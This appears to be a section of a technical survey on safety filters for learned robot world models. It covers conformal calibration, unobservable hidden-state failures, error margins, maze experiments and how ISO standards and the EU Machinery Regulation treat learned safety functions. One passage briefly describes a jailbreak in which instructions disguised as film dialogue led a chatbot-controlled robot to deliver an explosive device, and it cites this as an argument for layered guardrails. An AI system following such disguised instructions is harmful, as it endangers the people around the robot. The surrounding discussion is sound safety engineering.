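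The team used conformal prediction to limit the share of spill-causing movements the filter accepts to 12%. With 50 recorded spills, the threshold is the sixth-lowest predicted failure probability, because 51 × 0.12 is about 6. The threshold was 2% for the camera alone and 24% with the touch sensor. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the one with touch, but it refused most harmless pours. With a full bottle, the robot poured in 14% of 50 trials with either world model. With an empty bottle, it poured in 60% of trials with the touch sensor and 18% without it.

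Seo and Bajcsy face a similar problem because their camera doesn't show the weight of an egg or the oil on a spatula, so they plan for the worst plausible prediction. They also used this method to choose among actions proposed by a task policy, which raised the policy's success rate from 35% to 70%.

### A failure that never reaches the latent

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian prove that for some systems no filter on the latent can work, however well anyone trains it. A simple version of their example has a state with two numbers:

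ẋ₁ = u, ẋ₂ = x₂, safety h = 1 − x₁ − x₂

The robot has failed when h is negative. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so the latent z is just x₁. Suppose x₁ starts at 0 and the controller, which receives only z, applies no action when z = 0. Then x₁ stays at 0. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows as 0.01·eᵗ, and h reaches zero after ln 100 ≈ 4.6 s. If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there and the robot never fails.

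| Time | Latent | Action | Safety h, x₂ starts at 0 | Safety h, x₂ starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.48 |

A monitor is any rule that uses the latents and actions recorded so far to decide whether to raise an alarm. No monitor can detect this failure, because the two runs produce identical records. Both start with the same latent, so the controller chooses the same action. The latent changes at the rate u, which does not involve x₂, so the latents and actions remain the same in both runs. A monitor must therefore give the same answer in both. After 5 s, it either raises a false alarm in the safe run or misses the failure in the other.

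The proof covers value functions, ensembles and monitors with unlimited memory. Prediction error, the warning signal in Cao and Bansal's filter, does not help either, because a world model that predicts ż = u has zero error in both runs.

No certificate exists for this system. A certificate would have to assign each latent a value no higher than the true safety value of any reachable state with that latent, and at z = 0 the true safety value has no lower bound. A certificate can exist if the harm levels off. With h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·tanh(x₂), h is at least 0.5 − x₁ for any x₂ because tanh never exceeds 1, so keeping the latent at or below 0.5 is enough to ensure safety. Most real quantities have some limit, but the limit helps only if the robot is still safe when the hidden quantity reaches it.

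The paper also gives a physical example, in which a cart balances a pole on a track that extends 2 m to either side. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole moves the same way wherever the cart is. In two simulated runs with identical latents and actions, the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 1.8 s in one run and 9.0 s in the other.

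If the hidden quantity influences the latent even slightly, a monitor can in principle compute it from the record. For example, if ẋ₁ = u + c·x₂, then x₂ = (ẋ₁ − u)/c. But if c is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured ẋ₁ becomes an error of 1 in x₂, which is as large as the robot's initial safety margin.

### Why training permits this

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) show in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that an encoder can drop such a quantity even when training succeeds. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), world models that learn to predict the next latent without reconstructing the image. In place of reconstruction, a second training term keeps the latents spread out so that they don't become identical.

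They prove that an encoder can minimise both terms while dropping every unstable part of the state. In their construction, the unstable part does not affect the stable part, so a latent that contains only the stable part is perfectly predictable. Rescaling that latent gives the required spread. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls the missing property decision-critical fidelity, which means that a model preserves the differences that can change whether a plan is acceptable.

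To prevent this loss of information, Toso and colleagues add a network that must reconstruct a sequence of actions from the latents at its start and end. For linear systems, they prove that if the reconstruction is perfect, the encoder keeps everything the actions can change within that sequence. The encoder can still drop a hazard that the robot's actions cannot change, such as a fixed obstacle.

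### A guarantee with two margins

If the dropped information has only a limited effect on safety, a barrier function on the latent can still provide a guarantee about the real robot. This requires one safety margin for errors in the latent dynamics and another for different states that map to the same latent.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derived the margin for model error. Let φ be a barrier function on the latent that may fall by at most αφ per second according to the latent model. Let γ be the largest error in the predicted rate of change of the latent, and L the steepest slope of φ. On the real system, φ then satisfies

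φ̇ ≥ −αφ − Lγ

When φ has fallen to −Lγ/α, the right side is zero and φ cannot fall further. The margin is therefore Lγ/α, which is finite if the model error and the slope are bounded over the whole region where the robot operates.

In one example, two vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The engineers compress six state variables by hand into three: the two components of relative position and the heading of the controlled vehicle. An unmodelled disturbance can push the vehicles together at up to 1 unit per second. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the filter enforces a distance of 5. The controlled vehicle reached its goal without violating the 4.5 limit, even though the simulated disturbance always pushed in the worst direction.

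Lutkus and colleagues deal with states that share a latent by treating the latent as unsafe if even one of those states is unsafe. In the counterexample, this makes every latent unsafe, so their theorem remains true but permits nothing. *Latent Safety Filters* instead measures how much safety the sharing can cost. For each latent, the engineer picks a reference state. The fibre defect D(z) is the furthest that the true safety of any other reachable state with the same latent can lie below that of the reference state. If φ(z) never exceeds the safety of the reference state, and the robot starts where φ is at least −Lγ/α, then at all times

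h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D_max)

The left inequality follows from the definition of D, and the right one from the model-error result. This lower bound can be negative, so it does not yet guarantee safety. The engineer has to build both margins into the barrier and check that the robot can still satisfy it.

The defect is finite when true safety cannot fall without limit among the reachable states that share a latent. This holds, for example, if the hidden quantity always decays towards a level that depends on the latent. Suppose ẋ₂ = x₁ − a·x₂ and h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, with x₁ held at 0.5 and x₂ starting no higher than 0.8. The latent barrier 1 − z is 0.5 throughout, while x₂ approaches 0.5/a:

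- With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so the defect is 0.4 and true safety is at least 0.1.
- With a = 0.25, x₂ approaches 2, so the defect is 1 and true safety can fall to −0.5.
- As a approaches zero, the defect grows without limit.

The paper proves that, for linear systems under some technical conditions, the defect is finite exactly when safety does not depend on any hidden quantity that grows on its own. An encoder may therefore drop a growing quantity that does not affect safety.

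*From Points to Sets* (2026) extends the method from Lutkus's team to robots that know their state only approximately, by checking every state within the estimate's error. With this method, a quadrotor carrying a suspended load avoided collisions on every passage, compared with 20% of passages when the system checked only the estimate. More accurate sensors shrink the set of states to check, but they do not separate states that the encoder maps to the same latent.

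Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian also estimated both margins for 60 learned encoders of the cart and pole. They trained half of the encoders with an extra term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent. This lowered the median defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at its ends. The model error was somewhat higher on average with the extra term, so it could not be used to identify the better encoders. The estimated margins left room for a guarantee with 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the term and with none of the other 30.

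One encoder trained without the extra term let the cart reach the end of the track while its barrier value was still 0.26. The other 59 encoders kept the cart on the track, so those trained with and without the term differed far more in the safety guarantees they supported than in how the cart behaved. The estimates come from samples, and these encoders took the physical state as input, not images.

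### Measuring the confusion in a maze

Computing the fibre defect requires the true state, which a robot with a camera does not have. Mootz and colleagues therefore compute a similar measure, the overlap, from recorded actions labelled as safe or hazardous. They sort the latents into 100 groups and the actions into nine, which gives 900 cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous action.

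Suppose that 100 safe actions fall into three cells. The first cell has 60 safe actions and no hazards, the second has 30 safe actions and one hazard, and the third has 10 safe actions and 20 hazards. The overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard has to refuse the second and third cells, which contain 40 safe actions. It can accept the first cell, so the minimum share of safe actions it must refuse is 40%. The same argument proves the result for any number of cells.

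The overlap can be used to compare encoders, but it does not set a limit for every possible filter. A trained filter can make different decisions within the same cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. The overlap also falls as the cells get smaller.

In the experiment, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. A block sits in a random place, where the camera shows it but the measurements of the ball's position and speed do not. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows. The team compared three latents:

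- **Planner's latent:** the world model learns without safety labels, and the filter uses its latent.
- **Jointly trained latent:** the world model also learns to predict the safety labels.
- **Separate latent:** a second, smaller encoder learns from the safety labels alone, and the planner's world model stays unchanged.

For each latent, the team trained a classifier and calibrated it to accept at most 2% of hazards:

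| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes with a wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes with a block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

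Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of episodes ended in a contact. The filter with the separate latent thus prevented most contacts without reducing the share of goals reached. It allowed more wall contacts than the other two filters, which often stopped the ball altogether. With those two filters, the ball ended short of its goal without any contact in more than 60% of the episodes in which the goal was reachable.

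The team also tested 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and action, where only the block's position determined whether the action was safe or hazardous. The planner's latent was practically identical within each pair, and its filter always gave both scenes the same result, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. With the separate latent, the filter was correct on both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

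This world model was the one from Toso's team, including the term that reconstructs actions. That term probably failed to help because the ball cannot move the block, so working out which way the planner pushed the ball does not require the block's position. A second encoder could recover the block because it was visible in the images, but it could not have recovered the temperature of the wax, which the colour images barely reveal.

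The results come from one simulated maze and one world model, with one training run each for the planner's latent and the jointly trained latent. The joint training used only one weight for the safety labels, and a higher weight might have preserved more of the block. In the runs with the planner, the filter on the separate latent used a different classifier from the one that produced its results on recorded actions. The calibration data consist of random actions, so the 2% bound does not formally cover the actions a planner chooses.

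### When a 2% average hides a 15% risk

All three filters met the 2% bound within sampling error, but the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The bound applies to the average over all hazards. If the block caused 10% of them, for example, accepting 15% of those would add only 1.5 percentage points to the total. The filter could then stay below 2% by accepting very few of the hazards at the walls, which it can detect from the ball's position and speed.

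No useful bound can hold at the chosen rate for every case without further assumptions, so *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a weaker guarantee, which covers every group that makes up at least a given share of the cases. The paper proves that this guarantee also requires loose bounds, because no method does much better than calibrating everything more strictly.

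If the block again causes 10% of hazards in the maze, a filter that relies on stricter calibration to accept at most 2% of the hazards it causes may accept at most 0.2% of all hazards, because every accepted hazard might involve the block. When Mootz and colleagues calibrated for 0.2%, the filter on the planner's latent refused 67% of safe actions and the filter on the separate latent refused 28%.

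Naming the groups in advance is less demanding. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a method that achieves the chosen coverage for each group on a fixed list. If the list had included a group for hazards caused by the block, calibration would have exposed the 15%. The filter on the planner's latent could then meet the 2% limit only by refusing actions wherever a block might be, since the latent does not show where the block is. The team would also have had to think of blocks before calibrating, because the method gives no guarantee for hazards that are not on the list.

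## How these guarantees compare with what safety standards require

A robot's safety functions are protective tasks with defined triggers, such as stopping the arm when somebody comes too close. A manufacturer that sells a robot has to show that these functions work reliably enough for the harm they prevent. International standards describe how to show this, and in Europe a regulation determines who has to check it. The maze filters in the previous section aimed to miss at most 2% of hazardous actions, and neither the standards nor the regulation has a direct equivalent of that figure.

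### Dangerous failures per hour

ISO 13849-1 is a widely used standard for the parts of a machine's control system that carry out safety functions. The manufacturer rates each hazard by how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can usually get out of the way. This rating determines the required performance level, from a to e. Each level limits the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to work, such as a laser scanner's output getting stuck at "clear".

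| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the ceiling, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

These rates cover random hardware faults. The calculation assigns no failure rate to programming errors, because they are present from the start and cause a failure whenever an input triggers them. For software, the standard instead prescribes a development process that includes specifications, reviews and tests.

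Level d is typical for industrial robots. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for these robots, required it by default, along with a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition states the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly. It also includes the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066.

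ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, say it addresses hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, during intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The performance level the standard requires depends on the type of robot and the function.

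The rules for shared workspaces use the same worst-case reasoning as the corridor example at the start. If the system does not measure how fast a person walks, the engineer assumes 1.6 m/s straight towards the robot. A robot that needs one second and 1 m to stop must react at a distance of at least 2.6 m, plus allowances for its reaction time and sensor errors. Someone who runs can still reach it before it stops, even if every component works. The performance level excludes such cases, so a certified safety function also depends on assumptions about its surroundings.

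### A 2% miss rate beside performance level d

Suppose that a robot's task policy proposes one hazardous action per hour and its filter misses 2% of such actions. The filter then fails 0.02 times per hour, or once every 50 hours. This rate is 20,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour for performance level d.

The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the standard's figure is the rate at which equipment breaks, while the 2% is the share of wrong answers from equipment that works as designed. Even on a computer that meets level d, the filter would still let a hazardous action through every 50 hours. A broken scanner, meanwhile, can harm a person only if they approach before someone notices the fault.

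Connecting them requires a rate for the hazardous actions themselves:

missed hazards per hour = hazardous actions per hour × share missed in use

Both factors on the right are hard to obtain. The first depends on the task policy, the building and the people in it, so a team has to measure it in operation. The team has to estimate the second from the hazards the robot actually meets. One of the maze filters accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15% of those caused by the block, so it would accept more than 7% of all hazards in a place where the block caused half of them. To estimate injuries from missed hazards, the team would also need to know how often a later check catches the mistake and how often someone is close enough to be hurt.

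By the formula, to reach 10⁻⁶ per hour with a 2% miss rate, the task policy could propose only one hazardous action every 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years of continuous work. If it proposed one every hour, the filter could miss only one in a million. Conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 recorded hazardous actions to give a useful bound at that miss rate. A direct test would need about three million hazardous actions without a miss for 95% confidence.

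The guarantee per episode leads to similar numbers. Lindemann's team set a maximum risk of 5% per 30-second crossing for their pedestrian planner. If a car did nothing but cross intersections, that would permit six failures an hour. Reducing this to 10⁻⁶ failures an hour would take at least 7.2 billion calibration trajectories with the original method, and about 120 million with the single-score method that Rahaman's team used. These numbers show how much data a proof would need if it relied on data alone. The real failure rate may be far lower than the guarantee allows, and in the experiments it was usually lower.

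A worst-case guarantee avoids this data requirement because it permits no misses. But someone still has to estimate how often its assumptions fail, for example how often a person moves faster than the assumed bound, before the guarantee can support an hourly failure rate.

### Learned safety functions under EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It lists what machinery must achieve but sets no failure rate, leaving the numbers to standards. Under the regulation, software can count as a safety component, as can physical devices such as guards and light curtains.

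The EU machinery regulation's list of high-risk categories has two entries on machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The other covers machines that contain such systems. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, a third party must assess products in these categories, so the manufacturer cannot certify them itself.

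The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in a customer's warehouse clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers networks that stop learning before the robot starts work, as most of those in the preceding sections do. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because these networks evolved during training and the results appear in operation. On this reading, nearly every learned filter would need outside assessment.

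It is also unclear which components belong to the safety function. CORE's quadratic program contains no learned parts, but it keeps the robot out of regions that a vision-language model chose. An assessor would probably have to examine both, since even a correct program can't keep the robot out of a region the model failed to identify. With a latent safety filter, almost everything between the camera and the motors is learned.

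Several of the regulation's requirements bear directly on the research designs:

- **Changing rules:** the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, including while the machine learns. Adaptive conformal inference shrinks its error bound after a run of accurate predictions, so a manufacturer would have to show that the bound never becomes dangerously small. A fixed minimum would be one solution.
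- **Task and space:** a self-evolving control system designed for autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This is straightforward for a welding cell and awkward for a robot sold as able to do anything.
- **Records:** software that makes safety decisions must be able to record data about them, and the data must remain available for a year. Such logs could also supply the missing rate of hazardous actions.
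- **Errors:** mistakes in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Read literally, this leaves no room for a 2% miss rate. But the regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow a machine to meet every objective, in which case the design must come as close as possible.

The regulation excludes cars, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. It therefore does not apply to every system in the preceding sections, and some home robots may come under other rules.

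Machinery with a high-risk AI system was originally going to have to meet the technical requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, the EU changed this through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission must instead write requirements matching the AI Act's into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's start date did not change.

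*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the amendment as introduced at short notice and long disputed. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the decision concerning because AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to do. But the amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and August 2028 is also when the Act's own rules start to apply to AI built into other products. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that much depends on what the Commission writes.

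Manufacturers usually show compliance by following a harmonised standard, which creates a legal presumption that the product meets the requirements. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, reported in August 2026 that no such standard for AI was available yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until one is available, manufacturers may use standards harmonised under the AI Act. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of an expert group on machinery mention a review of about 670 existing standards, with restrictions planned where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. A manufacturer may therefore meet an established standard and still have to justify the learned part separately.

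ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives guidance on using AI in safety functions. It distinguishes technologies that existing safety standards can handle from those that need additional methods and those that have no adequate method yet. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a product could be certified against.

### Separate safety layers or safety in the policy

Researchers disagree about where to put a robot's knowledge of safety. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this knowledge belongs in separate layers that the main model cannot bypass. In their design, a monitor assesses what the robot perceives, plans and is about to do. A decision gate can then reject the plan or ask the user, and an action gate corrects the motor commands.

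They give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children might freeze the robot while it holds the pan. If the two gates work together, the monitor turns the danger into a region the action gate can enforce, with a clearance of 1.0 m instead of the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision. The robot then slows down and puts the pan further away.

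Their main argument is that training cannot prevent every mistake, because recorded data rarely contain catastrophes and even a well-trained model encounters situations its training data didn't cover. Without a separate safety layer, a bad decision then reaches the motors unchecked. Engineers can also test and update such a layer without retraining the robot's main model.

The Machinery Regulation supports this design in one respect, because the special assessment for machines with built-in learned safety systems covers only those systems. With a small safety module like FEARL's, an assessor might be able to leave out most of the large model, but has to assess the whole model if the safety function is trained into a vision-language-action model.

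*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) also calls for layered guardrails that take context into account, because people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions. Scheffler, writing for the University of Pennsylvania, describes a case the paper cites, in which instructions disguised as film dialogue got a chatbot to deliver an explosive device. Refusals that depend only on the model's training are vulnerable to this kind of attack. Where the risks call for it, the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts, so a manufacturer that relied on such refusals would find it hard to show that it complies.

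*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for building safety into the robot's own model. The paper rejects the idea that a team can build a capable robot first and make it safe afterwards, but it still includes guardrails as a final, complementary layer.

One of their reasons is that separate layers can create new dangers. If two layers represent the scene differently or act at different times, the robot may do something unsafe that neither layer would have caused alone. A correction can cause trouble, as when AEGIS pushed arms into unfamiliar positions where the policy behaved erratically.

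They also argue that a guardrail for a robot with many skills needs an equally broad understanding of safety. The hazards they list include mixing bleach with ammonia and handing an uncut blueberry to an infant. A filter that recognises all such hazards can hardly be small and easy to check, though this was the main attraction of a separate layer. Some hazards also depend on what happened earlier. A robot that remembers loosening a lid can choose a different grip later, whereas a filter that has only the current image may miss the danger.

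Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that training also has difficulties. Additional safety training may erode a model's general abilities. Practising rare accidents on real robots is expensive and dangerous. A world model could replace that practice, but its predictions are unreliable for events absent from its training data.

In the formula above, safer training lowers the number of hazardous actions per hour, and a separate filter lowers the share that gets through. Suppose training removes 98% of the hazardous actions in the illustration. If the filter still misses 2% of the rest, the rate of hazardous actions getting through falls from 0.02 to 0.0004 an hour. But if training removes exactly the obvious hazards that the filter used to catch, all the remaining ones get through, and the rate stays at 0.02 an hour.

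Much therefore depends on whether the policy and the filter fail in the same situations. Kim and colleagues want their guardrail to share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks. They concede that this independence is hard to ensure when both use foundation models, because models from different companies may have been trained on the same data. They call for ways to measure the shared risk of failure. Without such a measurement, multiplying the two rates is unreliable. The same is true of two guardrails in series.

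### When a stop is unsafe

Most safety functions in industrial standards end by stopping the machine, which usually makes it harmless. But a household robot may be holding something when it stops. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 s to stop and the tilt was 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop is safe only if the robot begins it earlier, so when to intervene depends on what the robot is carrying.

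They propose judging the whole system by two properties. Protection validity means that the constraints the robot enforces still match the safety requirement in the current situation. Reachability analysis doesn't check this, because it assumes the failure set is correct. Protection viability means that the robot can still satisfy the constraints, which is close to staying outside the unsafe set in reachability analysis.

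In their main example, a robot has to move a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still pull it off the table by the cord, so a filter that checks the distance between arm and pitcher would enforce the wrong constraint even if it worked perfectly. If the robot cannot tell where the cord runs, they want it to look from another side or ask, and to leave the lamp alone if it still cannot tell. Leaving the lamp alone fails the task but keeps the pitcher safe, which they call safe non-completion.

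This view differs from both sides of the dispute over separate layers. The planner, the monitor and the controller may each behave as designed while all relying on the same outdated picture of the scene. Tsai and colleagues see better models, more safety training, formal methods and narrower conditions of use as complementary, and want tests to follow a single protection from the request to the physical result.

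Such tests would change one safety-relevant fact, such as whether the cord is caught or a glass is hot, while keeping the task the same. Testers could then use a simulator to search for variations that bring the robot closer to causing harm, and check the worst cases in a controlled physical arena. Sinha and colleagues also expect a safety case for a general-purpose robot to rely heavily on simulation and other offline tests, because testing dangerous situations in the real world is unsafe. They want statistical methods that combine many imperfect simulations with a few real trials.

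Searching for worst cases is a good way to find faults, but it does not produce a failure rate, because it deliberately picks situations that are rare in use. To show fewer than 10⁻⁶ failures per hour from operation alone, a manufacturer would need about three million failure-free hours for 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would take 125 days to reach that total, and a major update to the model in that time could mean starting again.
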